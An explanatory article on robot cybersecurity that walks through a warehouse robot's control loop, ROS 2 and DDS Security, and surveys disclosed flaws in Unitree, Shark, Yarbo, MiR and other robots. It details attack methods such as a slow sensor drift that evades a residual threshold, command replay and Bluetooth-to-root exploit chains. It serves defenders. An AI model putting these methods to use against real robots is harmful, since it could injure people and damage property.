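# Protecting the decisions of autonomous robots from tampering, false inputs and malicious updates

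## How a robot's control loop works and where it can be corrupted

An autonomous robot, such as a warehouse cart, delivery drone, self-driving car or humanoid robot, moves and acts in the physical world without a person steering each movement. It runs a control loop, a repeated cycle in which it senses, estimates its state, decides and moves. Robot security is the study of how an adversary could corrupt that cycle and how engineers can prevent the corruption, detect it or limit the damage. Most of the field's tools come from ordinary computer security, but a corrupted decision in a robot leads to movement, which can cause physical damage that restoring a backup can't undo.

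### One cycle of the loop

The running example is a warehouse robot that carries goods from storage racks to packing stations. Its numbers are illustrative. It drives at 2 m/s, brakes at 2 m/s², updates its position 10 times a second, replans about once a second and corrects its motors about 1,000 times a second. It needs one second and one metre to stop from full speed (the braking distance is v²/2a, here 4/4).

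A cycle begins with the sensors. A laser scanner, or lidar, measures distances to the racks, cameras record the aisle, and encoders count the turns of the wheels. *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics* (Neupane, Mitra and colleagues, 2023) describes the next stages as a chain in which each stage's output is the next one's input. Perception turns sensor data into obstacle positions and a map of free and occupied cells, planning turns the map into waypoints, and control turns the waypoints into commands for the motors and other actuators that produce motion.

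Before the robot can plan, it needs to know where it is, and no sensor reports that exactly. The software therefore combines a prediction with a measurement, a step known as state estimation. Suppose the last estimate put the robot 10.00 m down the aisle. A tenth of a second later, at 2 m/s, it should be at 10.20 m. The lidar, matched against the map, gives 10.30 m. The difference of 0.10 m is the residual, and the estimator moves its prediction part of the way towards the measurement:

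new estimate = prediction + K × residual

K lies between 0 and 1 and expresses how much weight the measurement gets. With K = 0.4 the new estimate is 10.24 m. (The Kalman filter, the standard method, recalculates K at every step from the expected errors of both sources.)

An AI model then uses the position, map, camera images and task to plan a path to the packing station. In some robots, this work and part of the next stage are done by a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. The motor controller compares the wheel speed required by the path with the speed measured by the encoders, and adjusts the current to reduce the difference. The wheels turn, the sensor readings change, and the cycle starts again.

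Each stage uses the previous stage's output. If an attacker shifts the position estimate one metre to the left, the planner computes a path that is correct only for that false position, and the motor controller follows it.

### Different rates, different deadlines

| Stage of the warehouse robot | Time per cycle | Distance covered at 2 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Motor correction | 1 ms | 2 mm |
| Position update | 100 ms | 20 cm |
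| Replanning | 1 s | 2 m |

The rates differ because some computations take longer than others. Correcting a wheel speed takes a little arithmetic, while planning a route takes a search through a map or a pass through a large neural network. Nav2, an open-source navigation package, replans once a second by default while the robot keeps following its current path. Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* explains that without this limit, the software would send the planner useless requests at its own update rate of 100 Hz. In *Introducing Helix 02*, the humanoid maker Figure describes a system with a wider range of rates. A slow layer handles scenes and language, a faster one sets joint targets at 200 Hz, and a third handles balance at 1,000 Hz.

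The drawback of this arrangement is that the fast stages act on old information. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026), a benchmark of robot models, gives an example in which the robot executes a command every 50 ms but the network receives a new image only every 400 ms. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, guidance from a slow layer can age by a full update interval, plus the time taken by computation and communication. If a pallet falls into the aisle just after the warehouse robot's planner has taken in its images, the robot can travel 2 m before the next round of planning begins, and it then needs another metre to brake. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes an earlier model whose fast part uses the slow part's latest output however old it is. If that description is accurate, the fast part would not detect that an attacker had delayed the slow part.

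A defence has to fit into the same schedule. The warehouse robot travels 10 cm during a 50 ms check, which is tolerable if the check runs once per plan. If the same check ran before every motor command, it would miss 50 deadlines in a row. In *SoK*, a review of humanoid security, Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) put the deadlines of real-time control at typically 1 to 10 ms and conclude that a security mechanism that misses them prevents nothing and only helps the investigation afterwards. They cite an experiment in which delays of microseconds in a shared processor made a small humanoid's 1,000 Hz balance loop miss its deadlines, and the robot fell over. Their conclusion holds for a robot that has to balance, but it seems too strong for a wheeled robot that can simply stop. A detector that needs half a second adds one metre to the warehouse robot's stopping distance, but the robot may still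 avoid the collision.

### ROS 2

Parts that run at different rates need a way to exchange data, and on many robots Robot Operating System 2 (ROS 2) provides it. Despite its name, ROS 2 is open-source software that runs on top of an ordinary operating system such as Linux. Macenski, Foote and colleagues (2022) describe its structure in *Robot Operating System 2*. An application consists of software units called nodes, each with one job. A node publishes messages on a named channel, called a topic, and every node that subscribes to the topic receives them. Nodes can also send each other direct requests (services) or start long tasks that report progress and can be cancelled (actions). ROS 2 sends the messages using an industry standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS), whether the nodes run on the same computer or different ones. In the warehouse robot, a lidar node would publish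 scans, an estimator would publish the position, and a controller would publish speed commands.

Senders and receivers need not know each other, which helps development. Macenski and colleagues point out that a developer can watch the messages on any topic by subscribing to it. An attacker on the same network can do the same unless the designer configures the authentication, encryption and access control that ROS 2 offers. Moulard, Hortala and colleagues (2019) observe in *ROS 2 Robotic Systems Threat Model*, a draft from the ROS 2 community, that without these protections any node can also publish to any topic.

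### Why protection against accidents is not enough

Safety engineering protects people and property from faults and accidents, such as a broken sensor, a worn brake or a worker stepping into the aisle. Security deals with deliberate attacks. Engineers usually handle faults with redundancy, but the calculated reliability depends on the assumption that components fail independently, and an attacker can make several fail at once.

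The warehouse robot could get its position from three sources: the lidar, a camera that reads markers on the ceiling, and radio beacons. If the software takes the middle value of the three, one wrong source does little harm. If each source is wrong in one hour out of 1,000 and they fail independently, two will be wrong in the same hour about three times in a million (3 × 0.001²), and even then they must err in the same direction to shift the middle value with them. That estimate doesn't apply to an attacker who reaches the network that carries all three readings, because the attacker can change two of them to the same false position and make the middle value wrong every time.

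Corrupting one sensor can be enough to mislead the robot. Suppose it relies on the lidar and the filter above, and the designer adds a rule that rejects any residual over 30 cm. The rule catches a broken lidar that jumps by a metre, but not an attacker who shifts the lidar's position reading by 2 cm more at every update. With K = 0.4 the residual settles at 5 cm, while the estimate drifts by 20 cm a second and is about a metre out after five seconds. The wheel encoders do not expose the drift, because the filter uses them only to predict the next step from the last estimate, which is already wrong.

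Surve and colleagues report an attack on self-driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The software combines readings from several sensors to estimate the vehicle's position. The researchers spoofed the satellite positioning signal (spoofing means feeding a robot a false signal or identity that it accepts as real). This moved the combined estimate sideways by more than 10 m within minutes, while the software kept reporting a normal status.

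Attackers can target a robot's safety equipment. *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) describes how one change to a transport robot's safety program could disable both its laser scanners and its emergency stop. The maker has since fixed this flaw.

### Integrity, authenticity, freshness, availability

Security engineers describe a defence by the properties it protects. *Integrity* means nobody has altered the data or software without permission. *Authenticity* means a message or file comes from the party it claims to come from. *Freshness* means the message or file is current, not an old one sent again. *Availability* means the robot and its data are ready when needed, which in a control loop means before the deadline.

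A message can be intact and authentic but out of date. At 9:00 the warehouse's fleet server, the computer that assigns tasks, tells the robot that aisle 7 is clear and that it may proceed. An attacker records the message and sends it again at 9:10, when a worker is kneeling in the aisle. If the robot obeys, it could injure the worker. Nagaraja, Bahsi and da Cunha (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Actuation*, list this replay of once-valid commands among the threats to a ground robot whose planner is a large language model.

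Availability often conflicts with the other three. A robot that stops at every doubtful message is easy to paralyse, and Moulard and colleagues include an attacker who sends bad commands to trigger the emergency stop. But Nagaraja and colleagues warn that a robot may continue its last action indefinitely if it does not stop when its link fails. Engineers can partly address this through how they phrase commands. Moulard and colleagues recommend "go to this point" over "keep this speed", because the first command ends by itself even if the network goes down.

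Moulard and colleagues treat physical safety as part of integrity, as does University of York's *cobots threat modelling*, a guide to robots that work beside people. Nagaraja and colleagues make it a separate objective. Keeping it separate is clearer, since a robot can run unaltered software on unaltered messages and still hit someone. None of the four properties guarantees that data is accurate, either. If someone places a mirror in the aisle, a lidar with perfect cryptographic protection will still deliver intact, authentic and fresh measurements of an aisle that does not exist.

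### Three kinds of attack and four kinds of access

Tampering changes messages in transit or software on the robot. With false inputs, the attacker manipulates what the robot measures or the instructions it receives, and leaves the messages and software unaltered. The mirror is one example. In another, from Moulard and colleagues, a robot follows a person and moves faster the farther away the person is. A malicious tracking component reports that the person is very far away, so the robot suddenly accelerates. The component writes only to a channel it has permission to use. A malicious update arrives through the same route as the robot's legitimate updates to its software or AI model. It may even carry the vendor's genuine signature if the attacker has broken into the servers where the vendor builds its software.

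In the same draft, Moulard and colleagues score threats from 5 to 15 on damage, ease of attack and similar criteria. Altering a message between components scores 15, modifying an update 14, and replacing or manipulating a sensor 12. These are expert judgements about robots in general, and someone assessing a particular warehouse could reasonably reverse the order.

What an attacker can attempt depends mostly on access.

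| Access | What the attacker can reach | Example with the warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Fleet server, cloud services, remote log-ins | Sends false tasks with a stolen password |
| Nearby | Radio links and anything the sensors can pick up | Jams the Wi-Fi or puts up a misleading sign |
| Physical | Ports, cables, storage, sensor modules | Fits a device between camera and computer that alters the images |
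| Supply chain | Build servers, third-party parts, ready-made AI models | Adds a hidden function before the vendor ships an update |

Physical access and proximity matter more for robots than for servers in a locked room. Surve and colleagues note that humanoids work in hospitals and public venues, where anybody can walk up to them. Published analyses differ in which threats they cover. Nagaraja and colleagues include a user who unknowingly passes on a harmful instruction, but their findings do not cover attacks on the language model's supply chain or attackers who start with privileged access.

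### Signatures, codes and the root of trust

A *digital signature* uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a short string, the signature, from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If even one letter of the message changes, the check fails. Without the private key, nobody can feasibly compute a signature that passes. A vendor can therefore sign an update once and let thousands of robots check it, and no robot holds anything that would help a thief forge the next update.

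A *message authentication code* does a similar job with a single secret key that sender and receiver share. The sender computes a tag from the message and the key, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the two tags. This takes far less computing than a signature, so it suits fast traffic inside the loop. But anyone who can check a tag can also make one. If ten nodes share a key, a valid tag proves only that one of the ten produced it, so Moulard and colleagues call for a separate code for every pair of participants.

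Neither tool checks whether a message is recent, so the 9:00 message about aisle 7 would still pass either check at 9:10. To stop the replay, the sender has to include something that changes, such as a counter, the time or a random number that the receiver has just issued, and the receiver has to reject anything out of date.

Both tools also work only if the program doing the checking is genuine. An attacker who replaces that program can make every check succeed. Checking therefore has to start from a *root of trust*, a small component, usually hardware, that must be trusted before anything else can be checked. It might be a chip with a fixed public key and start-up code that nobody can rewrite. The chip checks the first program, and that program checks the next. Engineers still have to trust the root, but it is small enough for them to examine closely.

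The value of any framework depends on what it guarantees, against whom, and what its users must trust for the guarantee to hold. For example, a message authentication code with a counter, used on the link between the fleet server and the warehouse robot, guarantees that each command the robot accepts came unaltered from a holder of the key and is not a repeat. This guarantee holds against a nearby attacker who can read and inject radio traffic, although that attacker can still jam the link. The operator must trust that both ends keep the key secret and that the server is sound, because an attacker who controls the server can send malicious commands with valid codes.

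## What security flaws in deployed robots show

The security company IOActive (2026) reports that its researchers found nearly 50 flaws when they assessed over a dozen robots in 2017. Finding a flaw does not show that anyone has used it, so this section distinguishes three terms. A *vulnerability* is a weakness that an attacker could use. In a *demonstrated attack*, someone, usually a researcher, successfully uses a vulnerability on a real robot. In an *attack by criminals or states*, the attacker uses one against someone else's robot for money, spying or harm.

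INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, describes a vulnerability in the firmware, or built-in software, of robots from Unitree, a Chinese maker of robot dogs and humanoids. (CVE numbers identify entries in a public catalogue of flaws.) Attackers could obtain the key material that protects firmware updates and so alter an update that the robot would then trust. But when the record appeared in February 2026, nobody had published a way to get an altered update onto a robot. IOActive, by contrast, had demonstrated an attack in 2018, when it infected SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots with trial ransomware that disrupted their operation and disabled the factory reset. No public report shows criminals or states using any of the flaws below.

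### Who is sending, and what they may do

*Authentication* establishes who is sending a command, and *authorisation* decides whether that party may give it.

The Vision 60, a four-legged robot from Ghost Robotics that armed forces and security teams use, did not properly authenticate the people and apps connecting to it. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) summarises an INCIBE advisory on three flaws in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without logging in, watch through its cameras, steer it and trigger its emergency stop. A modified app could join a live session without the operator noticing, so the robot apparently couldn't tell a genuine app from an altered one. An attacker on the local network could also disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control, which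 made the robot unavailable to its operator when human control was most needed.

Shark's robot vacuums had an authorisation flaw. Each vacuum authenticated itself to the company's cloud service with a digital certificate, but Shark had attached permissions that were far too broad. An attacker with the certificate from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same cloud region. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 bought two vacuums and used one to control the other. On models with a camera, this control included the live camera. Over 24 hours he also saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one region, and about 674,000 of those vacuums gave the kind of reply associated with the command feature. He did not take over those 674,000 vacuums, but the permissions may have exposed them.

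DJI made a similar mistake on its servers. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* reports that engineer Sammy Azdoufal was building an app to drive his DJI Romo with a games controller when he found he could control about 6,700 vacuums around the world.

Some makers left out authentication altogether on the robot's own network. GCVE's *CVE-2020-10271* (2020) records that transport robots from the Danish company MiR, which are similar to the warehouse robot, exposed their internal ROS messages on every network connection, including poorly secured Wi-Fi. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes the same kind of failure in Unitree's Go2 robot dog. The robot accepted programs from an unauthenticated sender through DDS, the messaging standard beneath ROS 2, and ran them as root, with unrestricted rights (CVE-2026-27509).

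Authentication is especially difficult while a new robot is being set up, because the robot has to accept its first Wi-Fi password over Bluetooth from a device it has never connected to. In 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack that took complete control of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids over Bluetooth. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* called it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

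### One key for the whole fleet

Even good authentication protects little if every robot holds the same secret. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found two layers in the G1's encryption. The first used one fixed 128-bit key for all devices. Such a key has 2¹²⁸ possible values, far too many to try, but anyone who extracts it from one robot has it for all the others, so the researchers put its effective strength at zero bits. The second layer scrambled data with a number generator that had only 2³² starting values, about 4.3 billion, which an ordinary computer can work through. They decoded this layer only in part, so they showed a vulnerability in the encryption but did not demonstrate an attack. They also observed the robot sending sensor data to two outside servers at 1.03 and 0.39 megabits per second, which is a privacy problem but does not by itself let anyone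 change the robot's decisions.

Yarbo's robot mowers, which weigh over 200 pounds, all had the same root password. SlashGear's *Attack Of The Killer Lawnmowers* reports that Makris, one of the two researchers behind UniPwn, could reach every active Yarbo in the world after getting into one. Owners could not permanently change the password, because each update restored it. The company told him it chose this design to help customers quickly. A shared password does let a technician repair any mower, but anyone who steals it can take control of them. MiR's control dashboard also had built-in credentials, according to GCVE's *CVE-2020-10270* (2020).

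### Unchecked input

Even a permitted sender can send something harmful, so software has to check what it receives. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* describes a failure to do this in PolyScope 5, the operating software of Universal Robots' collaborative arms (CVE-2026-8153). One of the software's remote interfaces passed text from the network to the operating system without neutralising the parts that the system would treat as commands. An attacker needed no login, but the owner had to have switched the interface on and the attacker had to be able to reach it. Universal Robots says its products should not be directly accessible from the internet, so an attack is more likely to come through an infected office computer on the same factory network.

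Attackers could exploit the second Go2 flaw, CVE-2026-27510, through the Go2 app on the owner's phone. The app stores small programs that users assemble from ready-made blocks. Laflamme and a fellow researcher altered the stored blocks, and the robot ran the result as root whenever someone pressed a chosen button on its controller. When a newer firmware version hid the messaging channels that their first attack had used, they looked for another route and found this one the same day. It led to the same vulnerable code, which Unitree had not repaired.

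### How the failures combined in the G1

In August 2026 Olivier Laflamme published two ways to take over the G1 EDU, a version of the G1 humanoid that Unitree lists as a separate model. The first, CVE-2026-76639, works from the local network. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), it combines three weaknesses: unauthenticated access to the robot's internal messages, a fixed key that any program on the robot could read, and an upload function that let files be written outside their intended folder.

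The other, CVE-2026-76640, starts over Bluetooth. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classifies it as missing authentication, but an authorisation failure in Unitree's cloud service was also an important part of the cause. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) explains that the robot accepted the first contact without pairing but required a secret key for the later steps. The cloud service gave that key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking that the account owned the robot. A stranger with the key could then exploit a memory error in the Wi-Fi setup code, which did not properly limit the length of its input, to run code on the robot as root.

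Laflamme then had one compromised G1 attack another within Bluetooth range, using two robots in one room. The UniPwn researchers had said the year before that their attack could spread from robot to robot in this way, and Laflamme's test makes that claim more credible for Unitree's humanoids. The test does not show how fast an infection would spread through a large fleet, or whether it would spread between robots running different firmware.

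Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) reports that the flaws affect G1 robots with hardware revision V1.0 and firmware 1.4.5 to 1.5.2, and that Laflamme reproduced the flaws on four robots. This evidence is narrower than Paganini's claim in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) that the method worked on any G1 within Bluetooth range.

### What the makers have fixed

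| Flaw | How far it went | State of the fix | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniPwn, four Unitree models | Demonstrated attack | Still open on 20 September 2025 | IEEE Spectrum |
| Go2, CVE-2026-27509 | Demonstrated attack | Original route closed by V1.1.11; EDU version likely to stay open | Laflamme |
| Go2, CVE-2026-27510 | Demonstrated attack | V1.1.13, 24 February 2026 | Laflamme |
| G1 EDU, both flaws | Demonstrated attack | Cloud check in July 2026; firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, not tested by Laflamme | Modern Robotics |
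| Universal Robots, CVE-2026-8153 | Vulnerability | PolyScope 5.25.1 | TechRadar |
| Vision 60, three flaws | Vulnerabilities | None reported | Modern Robotics |
| Shark vacuums | Demonstrated on the researcher's own machines | Cloud fix, 20 July 2026 | Modern Robotics |
| DJI Romo | Demonstrated access to other people's machines | Updates released; some concerns remained | SlashGear |
| Yarbo mowers | Demonstrated access to other people's machines | App partly repaired; firmware still open | SlashGear |

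A maker can repair a cloud service for every customer at once. Shark owners had nothing to install, whereas a factory has to update each Universal Robots arm before the patch protects it. But a cloud repair does not undo earlier leaks. Since July, a stranger can no longer get another owner's G1 key from Unitree, but anyone who got one earlier may still be able to use it.

Laflamme expects Unitree to leave CVE-2026-27509 unpatched in the Go2's EDU version because of the nature and requirements of that product. Customers presumably buy it to program the robot themselves, and they need some of the access that an attacker would want. Authentication could in principle distinguish these customers from attackers, so their need for access seems to be a reason to add a login.

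Repairs can be slow. Laflamme first wrote to Unitree on 29 October 2025, and the V1.1.13 patch arrived 118 days later, although he praises the company's security team for responding promptly throughout. A US import restriction also cites some of these flaws.

Evidence that criminals have exploited such flaws is missing. Rescana's web page on the G1 flaws reports no exploitation by criminals or state-backed groups, although its title says the flaws are being actively exploited. According to the page, the flaws were also not in the catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA had received no report of anyone exploiting the Universal Robots flaw either. This is only moderately reassuring, because attacks go unreported when owners don't notice them.

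### Does control of the main computer mean control of the motors?

Хакер treats root access to the G1's Locomotion PC as compromise of the whole robot, since that computer controls the motors, camera and speaker. This is usually right, because the motors carry out the commands they receive, but a motor can also have its own computer. Hackaday's *Unitree GO-M8018-6 Motor Reverse Engineering* (2026) describes the motor units of the Go2. Each has a position sensor, a current sensor and a microcontroller with its own encrypted firmware, and connects to the rest of the robot by a serial cable. If such firmware limits speed or force, an intruder on the main computer can't exceed the limit without also replacing the firmware. Thomas Flayols ran his own firmware on one of these motors, but he did it by working directly on the circuit board.

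A limit of this kind reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. If the warehouse robot's wheel motors reject any speed above 2 m/s, an intruder can still drive the robot at 2 m/s towards a worker, because the motors can't detect people. A separate safety controller that reads the laser scanner and cuts the power could stop the robot, provided the intruder can't reprogram the controller. One change to the safety program disabled that protection on the transport robot that Zhu and colleagues describe.

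An attacker can move a robot without breaking into its main computer. Shark's cloud service delivered an attacker's commands to a robot vacuum as though they were legitimate, and the vacuum's software carried them out.

### Counting flaws

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they use. Modern Robotics reports the group's first analysis of the database, which uses data up to 16 November. Of 1,134 records the group assessed, 897 (79.1%) describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and only 8 describe flaws that require someone to touch the hardware.

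Of the 255 records for robots alone, 167 (65.5%) describe flaws that an attacker could use over a network with no login and no action by the user. The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 (49.8%), compared with 90% for AI software. It also judged that 81 could seriously affect physical safety, but stresses that this is its own analysis and not a count of proven attacks.

VicOne, a security company that offers its services to robot makers, helped the group build the database. The company benefits when the problem looks large, which is a reason to check how the group sorted the records, but not to dismiss them, since the underlying disclosures are public.

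Some of the other 128 robot flaws may have been fixed without confirmation, because a maker may repair a cloud service without announcing it and researchers don't always retest. Physical attacks may also be more common than the 8 hardware records suggest, because the database doesn't capture attacks that need no software flaw, such as pulling out a camera cable or putting a misleading sign in an aisle.

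None of these numbers measures how often people attack robots. A flaw counts once, no matter how many robots the maker has sold or how many people have exploited the flaw. VicOne's own tally of "more than 20" in 18 months combines incidents with disclosures. The counts also depend on where researchers look. Laflamme and his colleague paid for a Go2 themselves and found their first flaw two days after it arrived, but few people can buy a military robot to experiment on. Unitree's long list of entries may reflect its prices and popularity as much as its engineering.

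Radical Notion's *openrobotics robot operating system Vulnerabilities* lists 33 CVE entries for ROS since 2020. Public attack code exists for 22 of them, yet none appears in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. To estimate how often robots are attacked, researchers would need incident reports from operators and the number of robots in service, which a database of disclosed flaws does not contain.

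## Authentic messages: controlling who may command the robot

Programs on MiR's transport robots and Unitree's Go2 acted on messages without checking who had sent them. ROS 2 includes a remedy called DDS Security, an extension of the DDS messaging standard that verifies identities and permissions and protects the messages. The SROS2 (Secure ROS 2) tools create the keys and files that DDS Security needs.

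### How programs find each other

ROS 2 keeps no central list of the programs on a network. In *Vulnerability Analysis of Cross-Layer Attacks on ROS 2*, Ryu, Lee and Park describe how programs find each other in two steps. First, each participant (DDS's term for a program or group of programs on the network) regularly announces its identifier and address to a shared group address. Participants that have found each other then exchange lists of the topics they publish or subscribe to, with data types and delivery settings. When a publisher and a subscriber match, the publisher sends messages directly to the subscriber.

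On the warehouse robot, this lets an engineer add a second camera without changing the other programs. But on an unprotected network, a stranger with a laptop can join just as easily and send speed commands that the motor controller can't tell apart from the planner's.

### Certificates, permissions and session keys

*ROS 2 DDS-Security integration* (Fazzari, 2019) lists five functions of DDS Security. ROS 2 uses three of them: authentication, access control (DDS's term for authorisation) and cryptography, which encrypts messages and detects changes to them.

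The robot's owner first creates a certificate authority, a key pair whose signatures all the robot's programs will accept. The authority signs a certificate for each program, a short file that links the program's name to its public key. According to ROS 2's documentation, six files are necessary:

| File | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Identity authority's certificate | Checks other programs' certificates |
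| Program's own certificate | Links its name to its public key |
| Program's private key | Proves that the certificate belongs to this program |
| Permissions authority's certificate | Checks the next two files |
| Signed governance file | Sets the protection rules for all participants |
| Signed permissions file | Lists the topics the program may publish or subscribe to |

One authority often does both jobs. The six files make up a security enclave, which can serve one program or several. When the warehouse robot's planner and motor controller start, DDS Security uses the files as follows:

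1. The two programs exchange certificates, and each checks the authority's signature on the other's.
2. Anyone can copy a certificate, so each side also sends a fresh random number, which the other has to sign with its private key. This is mutual authentication. A recording of an earlier exchange fails because the random numbers have changed.
3. In the same exchange, they agree on a shared secret by the Diffie-Hellman method. Each side combines a secret number of its own with a public value from the other. Both get the same result, which an eavesdropper can't feasibly compute.
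4. Each side checks the other's signed permissions file.
5. The planner generates a key for its wheel commands and sends it to the motor controller under the protection of the shared secret. Both sides derive temporary session keys from it.
6. A method known as AES-GCM encrypts each command and computes a message authentication code. The controller discards any command whose code does not match.

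If several programs subscribe to one topic, they normally share the publisher's key, so any of them could forge the publisher's messages. To guard against this, DDS Security can optionally add a separate authentication code for each subscriber to every message, which makes messages longer as the number of subscribers grows.

Encryption without authentication stops eavesdroppers but not attackers who can intercept and change messages. *AXON* (Sánchez de la Fuente, González-Santamarta and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative to DDS for ROS 2. Its default mode encrypts messages between computers with a method designed to withstand future quantum computers, but it accepts any certificate. An attacker between the planner and the controller could therefore open a separate encrypted connection to each and change commands in transit. The paper acknowledges this and leaves certificate checks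 to future work. AXON's other mode authenticates both ends using a secret key that each pair of computers must already share.

### A camera that may not drive

Authentication establishes that a message comes from the camera program. Whether that program may command the wheels depends on the permissions files, which for the warehouse robot could contain these rules:

| Program | May publish | May subscribe to |
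|---|---|---|
| Camera | Images | Nothing |
| Planner | Wheel commands | Images, position |
| Motor controller | Wheel speeds | Wheel commands |

If an intruder takes over the camera program and tries to publish wheel commands, the DDS software inside that program reads the permissions file and refuses. The intruder controls the program, so they can remove this check. But the motor controller has the camera's original permissions file from step 4, and its own DDS software rejects the commands because the camera program, despite having proved its identity, isn't authorised to send them. Adding wheel commands to the permissions file doesn't work either, because the authority's signature would no longer match.

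A virtual private network (VPN), which encrypts traffic between approved computers, would not stop this intruder. Mejía, Cervera and Marín (2026), in *Cybersecurity*, point out that a VPN protects the channel but does not enforce permissions for individual topics.

Mejía and colleagues tested SROS2 on a Unitree Go2 Pro, using a small Jetson Orin Nano computer as the robot's gateway. Three other computers were on the same Wi-Fi network, and two of them had valid credentials. The robot moved when an authorised computer sent speed commands, but stayed still when the third computer sent them repeatedly.

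SROS2 therefore kept out a stranger, but the test doesn't show that it would stop a compromised camera program, because all the robot's programs shared one enclave. A shared permissions file has to allow everything that any of the programs needs, including the right to move the robot. To enforce the rules in the table, the owner would have to create a separate enclave for each program and maintain more files. *SROS2*, which presents the tools, lists the upkeep of such files among the limitations.

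Permissions also restrict which topics a program may publish to, but not the values it sends, so a planner allowed to publish wheel commands can request 20 m/s as easily as 2 m/s. Surve and colleagues recommend that each interface between parts of a robot also check whether a message is within safe bounds and record it for audit. The receiving program has to do the bounds check.

Some components can't take part in DDS Security, but the owner can still restrict the network traffic that reaches them. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes how researchers put an ordinary hardware firewall between the main computer and the safety controller of a MiR robot, which mitigated a known flaw without changing the firmware. A firewall is cruder than a signed permission because it typically filters by address and type of traffic, but an owner can install one without waiting for the manufacturer.

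### When protection is off or messages stop

ROS 2 leaves security off by default, even when all six security files are in place. Once the owner switches it on, a program with faulty files still starts without protection unless the owner selects the Enforce strategy. This default could hide a mistake. If a wrong folder name makes both the planner and the motor controller start unprotected, they can still find each other, and the robot drives normally.

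Even a correct SROS2 configuration does not guarantee that messages arrive on time, or at all. The robot's programs do not yet share a key when they first announce themselves, so these announcements have to stay readable, and an attacker can learn the programs' addresses from them. Ryu and colleagues used this information to redirect traffic through their own computer, where they could read and change messages sent without SROS2. Turning on SROS2 stopped them from changing the content, but they could still delay or drop messages, and ROS 2 did not detect the interference.

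In ROS 2, a deadline setting produces a warning when expected messages stop, and a lifespan setting makes old data expire. If the warehouse robot's motor controller starts braking after 200 ms without a command, the robot will have travelled 40 cm by then and will need another metre to stop. If an attacker holds back the message "aisle 7 is clear" and first delivers it ten minutes later, a counter alone does not detect the delay, because the message is not a repeat. With a lifespan of two seconds, the message would have expired, provided the sender's and receiver's clocks agree.

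### What protection costs

In *Real-Time Patient Monitoring with Heterogeneous Systems Using DDS-Based Communication*, Gambo, Islam and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of DDS Security on a hospital monitoring system. They used Connext, one of the DDS products that ROS 2 can run on, and two desktop PCs with six-core 3.1 GHz Intel Core i5 processors and 8 GB of memory. Over Wi-Fi, encryption and integrity protection raised the average delay from about 1.9 to 2.1 ms for 32-byte messages, and from about 3.5 to 4.0 ms for 8,192-byte messages. Throughput hardly changed, at roughly 30 to 42 megabits per second without protection and 30 to 41 with it.

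The warehouse robot travels 1 mm in the extra half millisecond, which is negligible for commands from the fleet server. The 1,000 Hz motor loop could not run over this Wi-Fi link in any case, because even an unprotected message took longer than one cycle.

The throughput figures depend on batching, in which the sender groups messages and encrypts each group in one operation. Batching suits logs, but an emergency stop should not wait for a group to fill. Without batching, protection reduced throughput for small messages sent over a cable. The largest message that Gambo and colleagues sent over Wi-Fi was 8,192 bytes, whereas an uncompressed 640 × 480-pixel colour camera image takes up 921,600 bytes, more than 100 times as much.

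Older measurements in *Security and Performance Considerations in ROS 2* (2018) were less favourable. SROS2 almost doubled the delay in some cases on a wired network, and the delay from encryption grew with message size. In the hospital tests over cable, however, the difference between protected and unprotected messages shrank as messages got larger. Encryption adds a fixed delay per message and a further delay per byte. Which delay is larger depends on the software and processor, so a robot maker should measure with its own images and computer.

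Processing power may matter more than delay on a small robot. Mejía and colleagues found that average processor use on the Jetson rose from 31.3% to 40.1%, and peak use from 64.8% to 89.0%. Peak memory use rose from 2,186 to 3,113 MB during start-up and then fell back. An AI model on the same processor would have to compete with the security software for processing time.

Not every message needs encryption. A wheel speed is rarely secret, so a message authentication code alone would often be enough. DDS Security allows authentication without encryption, but according to *SROS2*, the tools make it difficult to configure the two separately.

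### Malicious insiders and stolen keys

*On the (In)Security of Secure ROS2* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2022) examines what happens when one robot in a correctly configured group is malicious. That robot has a valid certificate, so the attacker doesn't need to break any cryptography.

ROS 2 has more than 500,000 lines of code, too many to model in full. The researchers extracted the functions that handle communication, described them in a formal language and listed the security properties they should satisfy. They then used a model checker, a program that systematically explores the states a model can reach, to search for violations. This led them to four flaws, through which a malicious robot could send messages to topics closed to it, read confidential messages and obtain information about the security settings. The researchers confirmed the flaws in simulation and on real robots.

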